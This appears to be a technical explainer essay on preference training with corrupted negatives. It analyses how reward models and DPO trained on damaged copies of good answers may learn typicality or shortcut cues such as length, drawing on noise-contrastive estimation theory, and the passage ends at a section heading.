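# Do corrupted negatives teach models to prefer typical outputs to good ones?

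## What is a corrupted negative, and what would it mean to prefer the typical to the good?

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled better (the chosen output) and one labelled worse (the rejected output). People or other models can supply the labels. A developer can also create a pair without a labeller by damaging a copy of a good output and using the damaged copy as the rejected output. The damaged copy is called a corrupted negative, and the original is called the reference output.

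Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. The reference output might read: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles." A short script creates a corrupted negative by changing "carbon dioxide" to "oxygen". The copy is indisputably worse, but it is less clear what a model would learn from the pair, because "oxygen" is both wrong and very rare at that point in a sentence about yeast. A learner that knew no chemistry, only which words tend to follow which, would also prefer the reference. One pair therefore can't separate being wrong from being unusual, and neither can a million pairs if the corruption makes every copy both worse and less usual.

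Other questions would separate them, such as how salt-rising bread, an old Appalachian loaf, rises without yeast. The correct answer is that bacteria ferment the starter and give off a gas that is largely hydrogen. A learner that had picked up the chemistry would score that answer high, but one that had picked up the usual wording would score it low, as if it were corrupted.

Developers put up with the ambiguity because natural negatives are hard to label. A natural negative is a rejected output that a model or person produced without being told to make it worse, so somebody has to establish that it is worse, and often they can't. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a medical model at Alibaba, where experts judged up to half of the response pairs to show no significant difference in correctness. In *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues,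 2026), two large models answered 2,134 questions about European financial regulation, and three judge models scored the answers. All three judges favoured the same answer and at least one found a wide gap on only 359 questions, about 17%. By contrast, developers can make a labelled pair for almost any prompt that has a good answer by damaging a copy of that answer.

### From pairs to scores, and from scores to a model

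A reward model gives each output a score, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. Training adjusts the scores until chosen outputs come out above rejected ones. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests in which every contestant has a hidden strength and only the difference in strength sets the odds. With y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one:

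P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here P is a probability and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1.5 points gives 0.82. The Bradley-Terry loss is the penalty that training tries to lower:

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

E stands for the average over the training pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.20 for a pair in which the chosen output scores 1.5 higher, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.70 for a pair in which the chosen output scores 1.5 lower. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the loss. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. The reward model learns about quality only from how somebody sorted outputs into y⁺ and y⁻, and it can lower the loss by using any feature that distinguishes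 the two groups, whether or not that feature was the reason for the label.

The next step uses the scores to change a language model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training answers x with y, and π₀ for the starting model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. The standard aim is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E now averages over prompts and over the model's own outputs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over those outputs: zero if the two models agree, and larger the further they drift apart. The number β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution, a trained model π₁:

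π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and the smaller β is, the faster the factor grows. Say the starting model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the reward model scores the rarer answer one point higher. The rarer answer's probability rises to 12.5% at β = 1 and to above 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the common answer scores one point higher instead, the rarer answer's probability falls to a few in a million at β = 0.1.

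Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rakhmasari and colleagues give the derivation in its usual form. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

and putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss makes the awkward term β log Z(x) cancel, since both outputs answer the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

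L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

The model lowers this loss by making the chosen output more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. The smaller β is, the more the odds between the two outputs have to shift to reach a given confidence. To reach 82% confidence on a pair, they have to shift by a factor of 4.5 at β = 1, and by a factor of more than three million at β = 0.1, the value that Rakhmasari and colleagues used. Spread over an answer of 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the larger shift is about 10% per token.

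A language model writes token by token, and the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a corrupted copy opens with the same words as the original, those tokens cancel in the loss's subtraction. The bread answer and its corrupted copy both open with "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off", so the loss depends only on the swapped term and the words after it. If the corruption rewrites the whole answer from its first word, nothing cancels, and the model also learns from every habit of phrasing that differs between the two texts.

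### Typical of what?

An output's typicality is its probability under some distribution, so the term is of little use until the distribution is named. Discussions of corrupted negatives tend to shift between three: the reference distribution p, from which the reference outputs come; the starting model π₀; and text in general, roughly all the human writing that a pretraining crawl has collected.

The same sentence can be typical under one of these and rare under another. For example, citing a numbered article of DORA, the European regulation on the digital resilience of banks, is routine in the European Banking Authority's official answers but very rare in text at large. Under the small starting model that Rakhmasari and colleagues trained, a Llama with three billion parameters, the probability of such a citation is presumably somewhere in between, and an invented article number may be about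 as probable as the real one.

Quality is how well the output serves the task, regardless of how common it is. Quality and typicality are usually correlated. For example, most people who write about baking know that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, so the common statement is also the true one. A learner that relied on typicality would therefore be hard to detect, since it would be right on most tests.

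In medical language, correct wording can be improbable. A common way to spot fabricated statements is to flag any token whose log-probability falls below a fixed cutoff such as −10. Xu and colleagues report that this method wrongly flags correct but rare terminology and so penalizes expert wording. They instead compare the least probable token of a medical term with the average for its sentence. In a correct sentence about a patient's ulcerative colitis, the average was −1.70 and the term scored −3.40, which is a probability of about one in thirty and a drop of only 1.70. In a false sentence that called "sodium guaiacol sulfate" a surfactant, the average was −1.13 and the term scored −19.41, about four in a billion. These figures come from inspecting a model's token probabilities and involve no preference pairs. They establish that low probability is a poor proxy for error. But the comparison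 still measures typicality, only relative to the sentence instead of a fixed cutoff. A true but surprising word in an otherwise plain sentence would show the same sharp drop, and "hydrogen" in the sentence about salt-rising bread may well be such a word.

A learner can prefer the typical to the good in a mild or a serious way. In the mild case, it scores the more probable of two equally good outputs higher. In the serious case, it scores a probable, mediocre output above an improbable, excellent one. How much either matters depends on which distribution defines "typical". A preference for outputs near the centre of p does limited harm if every reference output is superb, although it still marks down the best outliers. A preference for outputs typical of π₀ rewards the model for what it already does, while favouring what is typical of text at large rewards cliché.

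The harm people most often fear from such a pull is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many others would be just as good. If a novelist asks a hundred times for a villain's name and gets the same three names, each reply is fine on its own, so a judge who scores replies one at a time will miss the problem. Repeating an answer is not mode collapse when the question has only one right answer, such as "carbon dioxide".

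### Damage by rule

The bread example uses what seems to be the oldest method, which is to swap, delete or insert something according to a fixed scheme. This method suits outputs with a rigid structure.

*EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses secure messages between patients and clinicians at Yale New Haven Hospital. A correct output is a list of annotations, each with a code for the kind of communication, a more specific sub-code, and the stretch of the message that supports them. Suppose a script damaged such a list by deleting an annotation, putting in a wrong sub-code, or shifting the quoted stretch of text. Style and authorship would stay fixed, since lists of codes hardly have any, but other regularities would change. A deletion would make the list shorter. A wrong sub-code drawn at random from all 34 would mostly produce a combination that no correct annotation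 contains, because only 52 of the 306 conceivable combinations of the scheme's 9 codes and 34 sub-codes occur in the data. A model could reject such a combination without reading the message. The quoted stretches have a median length of four words, so a shift would often leave a fragment that starts or stops in the middle of a phrase.

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tries to keep length from revealing which output is the negative. The correct output here is also a set of extracted items. The pipeline uses a small model's real mistakes as negatives when suitable ones are available. Otherwise, it edits the correct answer by removing a few items, adding incorrect ones, or replacing some with an equal number of incorrect ones. When the small model omits items or adds false ones, the pipeline caps the difference in the number of items. Replacement controls length best because it leaves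 the number of items unchanged, but new items that look out of place in such a list can still reveal the negative.

Corrupting free text is messier. Rakhmasari and colleagues damage answers about financial regulation in four ways: they swap the cited law for another, swap the cited article for a plausible nearby article in the same law, replace a citation with a version that has lapsed or is not yet in force, or insert a fabricated claim. The swaps barely change length or style, but an inserted claim makes the rejected answer longer. They also describe dropping pairs when the judge models detected too little difference, which removes the subtlest damage and keeps the damage that a language model can detect.

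The paper gives two accounts of which answer is corrupted. In one, the corruption is applied to a copy of the preferred answer, so the two answers differ only where the corruption was made. In the other, it is applied to the answer that had already lost, which a different model wrote. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the preferred answer in 286 of the 359 pairs, and Apertus-70B wrote it in the other 73. On the second account, a learner could therefore get 80% of the pairs right by recognising Llama's style, without reading the citations.

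### Errors that a language model writes

A language model can introduce subtle factual errors into running prose, which rules cannot easily do. When Meta built image-reading versions of its Llama 3 models in 2024, it gave conversations from its training data to a text-only model, which introduced small but meaningful errors, such as a different object, a changed attribute or a mistake in a calculation. The original reply served as the chosen output and the edited reply as the rejected one. To train the reward model, Meta also altered words tied to the picture, such as numbers or visible text, so that scores would have to depend on the image.

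Edits of this kind keep length, tone and most of the wording. But the editor had only the text, so some of its changes may be detectable without the picture. If it changes a bowl of apples to a bowl of pears, the reward model needs the picture to spot the error, whereas it can reject a bowl of hammers from the sentence alone. Image captions altered by rule have the same problem. Meta also trained on human comparisons and on the model's own discarded samples, so we can't isolate the effect of the edited replies from the finished models.

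*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives the model that writes the negatives more freedom. The project adapts a language model to questions about military doctrine and defence news. For each of 20,000 questions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters received the question, the source passage and the good answer, and wrote a fluent but inferior answer with a prescribed defect. The answer could be incomplete, over-generalised, weakly grounded (adding claims that the source does not support) or confused about roles, procedures and the like. The same Qwen3 model had written the good answers, but under different instructions. The prompt for the good answers asked for a concise, complete answer from the evidence, while the prompt for the inferior ones asked for a plausible failure.

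The prompt specified a rejected answer between 60% and 120% of the length of the good one, and a later filter allowed 45% to 135%. Both ranges extend further below the good answer's length than above it, and an answer that omits key conditions will tend to be short. The filter also removed pairs whose vocabulary overlapped by more than 92%. This discards near-identical pairs, in which most of the text would drop out of the DPO loss, and leaves pairs that differ in phrasing throughout.

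One of these four defects, over-generalisation, weakens the worry about typicality. An over-generalised answer could appear anywhere, so it is probably more typical of text at large than the precise, doctrine-bound answer preferred over it. A model that learned from such pairs would learn to avoid the commonplace. Corruption can therefore make an output more or less typical, depending on the kind of damage and the distribution one measures against. About 19,000 of these pairs survived the filters and were used in training alongside 273,000 pairs of general preference data, making up between 6 and 7% of the mixture.

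Xu and colleagues at Alibaba took answers that users had liked or disliked and had a model work out the reasons. A language model then rewrote each answer. If users had liked the answer, the model degraded its strengths, and the rewrite became the rejected response in a preference pair. If users had disliked it, the model repaired its weaknesses, and the rewrite became the chosen response. A second model checked the labels.

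Rewriting in both directions makes "looks rewritten" a weaker cue to the label, an advantage the paper does not dwell on. If all the rewritten texts were losers, the cue would predict the label perfectly. In a sample of 100 pairs built on user reactions, the liked answers outnumbered the disliked ones by 64 to 36, so the cue would have weakened but not vanished. Length was a bigger problem. The table is terse, but it seems to show that the liked original was longer than its degraded partner in all 64 pairs, with means of 650 and 400. The lengths were close in the pairs built on disliked answers, at 517 and 537. Xu and colleagues saw the problem and balanced lengths in later sampling. They also found the label correct in 92 of the 100 pairs. The other 8 were apparently false negatives, outputs labelled worse that are in fact at least as good as the chosen ones.

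Developers damage reasoning as well as answers. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to write out a sequence of steps before it responds to a possibly unsafe request. The steps cover what the image shows, what the user seems to want, and what to do about it. Each step invokes a "virtual tool", which is a named text operation rather than a real program, and a plan fixes which tools may follow which. For 18,654 preference pairs, a model damaged the good sequence by leaving out essential steps, choosing unsuitable tools, breaking the logic between steps, or making the sequence end in an unsafe or poor reply. An omitted step shortens the sequence and may violate the permitted order. A learner could detect either from the sequence's form, without judging whether the request was dangerous. Broken logic is a better test, unless the break is just an abrupt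 change of subject.

*Weaver* (2024) presents a family of Chinese models for creative writing and a method called Constitutional DPO, which reverses the usual authorship by having a model corrupt texts written mostly by people. Professional writers and editors wrote more than 200 principles, for instance that the point of view should stay consistent with the outline, or that an outline should not be so general that it omits key plot points. Each principle came with one passage that followed it and one that broke it. The good texts were the highest-rated in each category. A GPT model identified the principle that best explained why a text was good, then rewrote the text to break that principle with as few changes as possible. This produced 25,000 pairs.

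The instruction to change little should hold length and subject steady. But the chosen text is human prose and the rejected text is human prose with machine-written patches, so a model could learn to dislike the patches for being machine-written. Whether that counts as a preference for the typical again depends on the distribution. The human text is typical of p by construction. But the starting model is itself a language model, and may well assign the GPT phrasing a higher probability. In that case, the training pushes the model away from its own usual phrasing, which might be a benefit for a writing tool, though it is not the lesson stated in the principles.

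### A good answer to a different question

All these methods make a text worse, which leaves signs of damage. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this. A model answers an instruction, writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and then writes a high-quality answer to the modified one. That second answer is used as the negative for the original instruction. For example, if a user asks how to get red wine out of wool, the negative might competently explain how to get it out of cotton.

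The same model wrote both answers, each meant as a good response to its own instruction, so fluency, style and authorship should match closely. Length can differ if one instruction calls for more, but the answers differ mainly in relevance. Without the prompt, the cotton answer is as typical as the wool answer, and a score for general polish would not separate them. But the cotton answer is less probable given the wool question, so a learner could still tell them apart by matching words in the answer to words in the question. The method also risks false negatives, since advice to blot the stain and use cold water may work for both fabrics.

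Wang and colleagues trained a judge on the pairs, just over 20,000 of them from instructions that call for reasoning, to write out its reasons before picking a winner. For each pair they sampled 15 judgments and dropped the pair if none agreed with the label, which probably removes some of the false negatives. They also compared the method with asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. On RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator picks the better of two responses, the untrained judge scored 75.4, the judge trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7, and the judge trained on answers to changed instructions scored 83.8. This fits the idea that deliberately bad answers are recognisable by their style and so teach less. However, this is a single comparison, and it concerns a judge rather than a model that writes answers for users.

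*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses no reference output. It prompts one model twice, once for a harmless reply and once for a harmful one, and labels the first reply as better. Neither reply is a copy of the other, so the rejected one is not a corrupted negative in the strict sense. It is not a natural negative either, because the model was prompted to write something worse. A weaker model, or a policy with noise added to its actions, by contrast, produces worse output without being instructed to.

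Yang and colleagues use two prompts, again because of the trouble with labels. Two replies to the same prompt are often about equally good or bad. In one of the paper's examples, both replies help the user smear somebody, yet an automatic judge rates one clearly higher. Opposite prompts make the replies differ more. To keep other differences small, Yang and colleagues make the prompts nearly identical on the surface, with a single contrasting description in parentheses. They consider this similarity often more important than a sharper contrast. They say they want two distributions that differ as much as possible in the chosen attribute and as little as possible in everything else. Replies to closely matched prompts can still differ in other ways, such as length. In the pair they print as an illustration, the harmless reply has 36 words and the harmful one has 19.

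## What does a reward learned from originals and damaged copies measure?

Statisticians have studied learning from originals and damaged copies as a way to estimate probability distributions, not to measure quality. If the damage meets one condition, their main result also applies to reward models, and the ideal reward measures only how typical an output is under the reference distribution. Other kinds of damage lead to different rewards, some of which favour rare outputs over common ones.

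### Estimating a distribution by telling data from noise

Many statistical models assign each possible output a positive number proportional to its probability. Turning that number into a probability means dividing it by the total over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute for texts or images. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) avoided this problem by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. If the classifier sees equal amounts of data and noise, the best classifier's log-odds that an item y is real are log( p(y) / q(y) ), where p is the data distribution and q is the noise distribution. They chose q themselves, so they could add log q(y) to recover log p(y).

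This works poorly if the noise looks nothing like the data, because the classifier can then succeed without learning much about the data's structure. In *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) therefore paired each data point with a perturbed copy and trained the learner to tell which was the original. In one test, the data lay near a ring-shaped surface in five dimensions. Independent noise mostly landed inside the ring, where data were scarce, while perturbed copies stayed close to it and reduced the estimation error to about a tenth of that with independent noise. The perturbed copies were corrupted negatives in form, but the data were synthetic numbers and patches of wildlife photographs that nobody had rated as good or bad.

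Write c(y′ | y) for the probability that the corruption turns y into y′, and f(y) for the learner's score. The loss is

J(f) = 2 E[ log( 1 + exp( −G(y, y′) ) ) ]

G(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′) + log( c(y′ | y) / c(y | y′) )

where E averages over originals y and their copies y′. The last term in G corrects for damage that runs more easily in one direction than in the other. Ceylan and Gutmann proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of f, the loss is lowest when

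f(y) = log p(y) + constant

Bayes' rule explains why. Take any two outputs u and v. A pair with u as the original arises with probability p(u) · c(v | u), and a pair with v as the original arises with probability p(v) · c(u | v). The best available log-odds that u is the original are therefore

log( p(u) / p(v) ) + log( c(v | u) / c(u | v) )

The correction term in G already supplies the second part, so the scores have to supply the first.

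If the corruption is symmetric, meaning that it turns u into v with the same probability as v into u, the correction is log 1 = 0. Because log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals −log σ(z), the loss then becomes −2 E[ log σ( f(y) − f(y′) ) ]. This is twice the Bradley-Terry loss, with the original as the chosen output and the copy as the rejected one. Doubling a loss does not change which reward minimizes it, so the ideal reward for a model trained on such pairs is log p. For answers to a prompt x, the reward is log p(y | x) plus a constant that can differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

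### Four good answers

Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, A, B, C and D, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the reference outputs. The corruption replaces an answer with one of the other three, each with probability 1/3, so it is symmetric. This is an unusual kind of damage, because the replacement is as good as the original and every rejected output is a false negative, but it isolates the effect of frequency.

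Out of 6,000 pairs, A is the original in about 3,000, and the corruption turns it into D in 1,000 of those. D is the original in about 300, and the corruption turns it into A in 100 of those. A is therefore preferred to D in 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs that contain both, or 10 out of 11. The Bradley-Terry model matches that rate when A's reward is ln 10, about 2.3, above D's. The same calculation puts A's reward 0.5 above B's and 1.2 above C's.

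Now suppose that D is the best answer, and rare only because few writers know it. The reference outputs are the same, so the corruption makes the same 6,000 pairs and the loss has the same minimum. D still scores 2.3 below A because the calculation doesn't include quality. A developer can bring quality in through p, by choosing reference outputs so that better answers are more frequent. *Weaver* did something similar by keeping only the highest-rated texts in each category. Among the selected texts, though, the ideal reward would still follow frequency.

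With human comparisons, by contrast, labellers who thought A and D equally good would split their votes, and the reward gap would be zero however rare D was. If they thought D was better, D would score higher. How often D appeared would affect only how many comparisons of D the reward model had to learn from.

Log p can separate good answers from bad ones when the bad ones are much rarer. If a poor answer made up one in a thousand reference outputs, it would score about 3.9 below D, and all four good answers would rank above it. But log p can't distinguish a good answer from bad ones that are equally rare, and it ranks good answers by how common they are, which nobody intended. Optimising a language model against that ranking can concentrate its output on A, depending on β and on what the starting model already favours.

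The theorem also describes the target of training, not the outcome of a finite run. One pair per prompt is too little data to measure how often A beats D, so the reward model has to generalise from features that mark originals across thousands of prompts. It learns at best a smoothed version of log p.

### Dividing by the source of the negatives

Bradley-Terry training omits the correction term whether or not the corruption is symmetric. The rewards in other cases follow by algebra from the log-odds above. They are not findings of Ceylan and Gutmann, although other authors have proved some of them separately.

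Let the negative come from a distribution q, independently of the original. Then c(v | u) = q(v), and the log-odds that u is the original become

log( p(u) / q(u) ) − log( p(v) / q(v) )

The ideal reward is log( p(y) / q(y) ) plus a constant. It measures how much more common an output y is among the references (p) than among the negatives (q). When the negatives are made by randomly swapping between four answers, q is equal for all four, so the reward is log p(y) plus a constant.

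*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for one positive example compared with one or more independent negatives. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result for DPO, which fits the same loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of r. If the chosen and rejected outputs are independent, DPO acts as if the reward were the log of the ratio between their distributions, even when no Bradley-Terry model generated the labels. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss from noise-contrastive estimation with a single noise sample, using the rejected output as the noise. All three results are theorems about distributions, so they cover natural negatives as well as corrupted ones.

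The ratio can reverse the ranking of the four answers. Suppose the negatives come from a weaker model that gives A, B, C and D 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the time. A pair with A chosen and D rejected then has a probability of 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, while a pair with D chosen and A rejected has a probability of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. D is therefore the chosen answer in three out of four pairs that contain both. The table gives each answer's ideal reward minus A's for four sources of negatives.

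| Answer | Share of references | Random swap | Drawn from the references | Drawn from the weaker model | Drawn from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 15% | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 5% | −2.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

D leads in the weaker model's column because the weaker model produces it even less often than the reference writers do, so its lead does not show that the reward identifies the best answer. If the weaker model gave D 10% of the time, D would drop below A again with no change in its quality.

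A corruption that edits the original can have the same effect as independent draws. The condition is that it be reversible with respect to some distribution q, which means that

q(u) · c(v | u) = q(v) · c(u | v)

for every pair of outputs. In a population spread according to q, edits from u to v would then be exactly as frequent as edits from v to u. The condition turns the ratio c(v | u) / c(u | v) into q(v) / q(u), and the ideal reward is again log(p/q). For example, a corruption could blank out a word and let a language model fill the gap. If the model's choices fit one consistent distribution over sentences, the process is reversible with respect to that distribution.

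In the question about salt-rising bread, the correct word, "hydrogen", is unusual. Suppose 60% of the reference answers name hydrogen and 40% name carbon dioxide, while the model filling the gap would write hydrogen 10% of the time and carbon dioxide 90%. The ideal reward is then 2.6 higher for hydrogen than for carbon dioxide, because the references use hydrogen six times as often as the model would. If the damage instead swapped the two words symmetrically, the difference would be only 0.4. Damage that follows the patterns of ordinary text thus removes the penalty for words that are merely rare in such text.

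If the corruption is reversible with respect to p, the ratio is one everywhere and the reward is flat. Both members of every pair are then equally likely to be the original, as in the column of negatives drawn from the references. In *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, Omer and Michaeli (2020) analyse a method in which the corruption is reversible with respect to the learner's current estimate of p. The learner therefore always starts by treating both members of a pair as equally likely to be the original, and it improves only where its estimate is wrong.

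Some corruptions are not reversible with respect to any distribution, and then no reward fits all the pairs. For example, a script might always turn the first of three equally common answers into the second, the second into the third, and the third into the first. Each answer beats the one the script makes from it, so the preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the reward model learns nothing from the pairs, even though each pair has a clear winner.

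### Negatives borrowed from other prompts

A developer can also use good answers to other prompts as negatives. The distribution q is then the whole pool of answers, and the ideal reward for prompt x is

r(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / p(y) )

where p(y) is the share of y in the pool. The ratio compares how probable an answer is after this prompt with how probable it is overall, so an answer that is common everywhere gains nothing from being common. "It depends on your circumstances" scores zero if writers give it equally often whatever the question.

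The same formula is the standard result in contrastive learning, in which a model learns to pick the item that belongs with another, such as the continuation of a stretch of speech, from among randomly chosen alternatives. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) proves that the optimal scoring function is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y), regardless of the number of negatives. The logarithm of that ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives a short derivation of it for the two common forms of contrastive training. The loss used here determines the score only up to a constant for each prompt.

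This erases the ranking of the four answers. Suppose their prompt accounts for 1% of the pool and nobody gives any of these answers to another prompt. A then makes up 0.5% of the pool and D makes up 0.05%. Each answer is 100 times as probable after its own prompt as in the pool, so each scores ln 100, or 4.6. Both general typicality and typicality among the answers to this prompt cancel out. If A also answered other prompts, it would score below D.

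The remaining reward measures relevance, which is only part of quality. A wrong answer that people give only to this question would also score 4.6, provided that it sometimes appears among the references. *Self-Taught Evaluators* falls somewhere in between because its negatives answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. Features shared by the answers to both versions tend to cancel, so the reward depends mostly on their differences.

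### Damage that runs only one way

Most corruption methods in use break an assumption behind all these formulas. A script that deletes items from a list never puts them back, and a model told to insert an error seldom turns a flawed answer into a reference output. If the references also never contain the damaged forms, the same output wins every time two given outputs are paired.

Ceylan and Gutmann's theorem covers only pairs that could have arisen in either order. Ryu, Shah and Wornell (2025), in *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, state this requirement as an equality between the set of pairs possible with the original first and the set possible with the copy first. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give a similar condition for independent noise, and illustrate it with data that are always positive and noise that is always negative. No classifier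 can learn the shape of such data from such noise, because it can tell the two apart by sign alone.

With one-way damage, the log-odds in favour of the original are infinite, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling towards zero as the reward gap widens. Suppose each damaged list is one item shorter than its original, and the reward is k times the number of items. The gap is then k for every pair, and the loss is 0.0067 at k = 5 and 0.00005 at k = 10. If each copy also contains one more error than its original, a reward of minus k times the number of errors gives exactly the same losses, so the pairs can't be used to distinguish the two rewards. Which one the model learns depends on its design and starting weights, and in practice probably on which cue is easier to learn.

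The argument that the reward must be log p also fails when damage is one-way. If the corruption never turns A into D or D into A, no pair compares them, so the loss doesn't constrain which one gets the higher reward or by how much. The model might still learn to prefer typical outputs, but only because typicality happened to separate originals from copies and was easy to learn, as could also happen with length or style. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained models rely on such cues.

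Once a learner finds one cue that separates originals from damaged copies, training does little to teach it others. Omer and Michaeli show that, in the conditional method, a pair's effect on training is proportional to the probability the learner still gives to the wrong order. At a gap of 5 between the two scores, that probability is 0.7%. In their example, photographs are paired with noisy copies. If the noise is strong, a learner can identify the noisy copy by its lack of smoothness, without an accurate model of what photographs contain, and further training then has almost no effect. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same problem in classifiers trained to tell images from pure noise. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that in DPO, driving the rejected output's probability to zero is enough to lower the loss, whatever happens to the chosen output's probability.

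The problem can arise even when the damage is reversible. A script that swaps two letters at random is symmetric because the same swap would undo the damage, so in principle its ideal reward is log p. But a garbled sentence is almost never a reference output, so a realistic training set would contain no example of the repair. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap between two distributions a density chasm. In its one-dimensional toy problem, the model estimated the ratio badly even though it could represent the right answer exactly, and exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly.

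### Small edits compare only neighbours

A natural remedy is to make the damage subtle, so that no crude cue gives it away. Ceylan and Gutmann worked out what happens in the limit. Suppose y is a list of numbers and the corruption adds symmetric random noise of size ε to each. For small ε, the loss becomes

J(f) = 2 log 2 + (ε²/2) · E[ Σᵢ ∂²f/∂yᵢ² + ½ ‖∇f‖² ] + smaller terms

The constant 2 log 2 is the loss of a learner that guesses at random. The expression in brackets is the loss of score matching, which *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) introduced. Score matching fits the slope of f to the slope of log p at each point and never compares points that lie far apart.

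Ryu and colleagues found that the limit is misleading for real samples. With finitely many copies, the random directions of the edits do not quite cancel, leaving an error term proportional to ε. As ε shrinks, this error becomes much larger than the useful term, which is proportional to ε². In a simulation with 10,000 draws from a bell curve, minimizing the loss estimated the curve's centre fairly well when ε was at least 0.01, but smaller values required many copies per original. When the damage is very subtle, many damaged versions of each reference output are therefore needed to get a usable signal from the pairs.

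Text is discrete, so its probability has no slope, but a model can compare each output with its neighbours, the outputs one edit away. Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022) adapted score matching to this setting in *Concrete Score Matching*, where a model learns the ratio of probabilities between each output and its neighbours. They proved that these ratios determine the whole distribution if a chain of neighbours connects every pair of outputs, because multiplying the ratios along the chain gives the ratio between the two outputs at its ends. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) links the ratios that DPO learns to those in *Concrete Score Matching*.

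The argument fails if the network is split into separate pieces. Suppose A and B are one-sentence answers, C and D are step-by-step explanations, and the corruption changes single words. It can turn A into B and C into D, or the reverse, but it can never turn an answer in one style into an answer in the other. Assume again that the corruption is symmetric. The loss then fixes A's reward at 0.5 above B's and C's at 1.1 above D's. Adding 100 points to both C and D changes neither gap, so the loss stays the same. D, the rarest answer, could therefore score any amount above or below A, and the rewards would fit the pairs equally well.

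*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) makes the same point about score matching in general, which it calls "completely blind" to how much probability each of two disconnected clusters holds. A path between the clusters helps only if the outputs along it have appreciable probability, because otherwise a sample will contain too few of them to determine the clusters' relative weights. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) demonstrates this with count data from a mixture of two Poisson distributions. A score-based measure recovered the mixture's proportions when the two distributions overlapped, but was almost the same for every proportion when they were far apart.

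Good written answers are likely to form clusters of this kind. Turning the usual explanation of why bread rises into the one for salt-rising bread means changing the organism, the process and the gas. The intermediate sentences, such as one in which yeast gives off hydrogen, are false and hardly ever appear as references. Word swaps would therefore teach a reward model to score each explanation above its own damaged versions, but the ranking of the two explanations would depend on how the model generalises. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may well favour the explanation that is more probable in text at large, but the loss doesn't require this.

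Larger edits can connect the clusters. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) describes recent score-matching results in which noise large enough to make clusters overlap preserves information about their relative weights. The counterpart for corrupted text would be to swap whole answers as well as single words. But large damage can also leave the learner with little to learn. In Omer and Michaeli's test on data that lay near a spiral, the learner missed the spiral's overall shape when the noise was small, but large noise put most copies so far from the data that the learner told the copies from the data early in training and learned almost nothing more from them.

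## When does optimising such a reward concentrate output on the commonest answers?

A reward equal to log p is higher for more common answers, but how often a trained model gives each answer also depends on the starting model π₀ and the KL coefficient β. If the starting model already reproduces the reference distribution, optimising this reward always shifts output towards the most common answers, slightly when β is large and almost entirely when β is small. If the negatives are samples from the starting model, the reward is no longer log p, and the shift can disappear or even go towards the rarest answer.

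### The exact optimum

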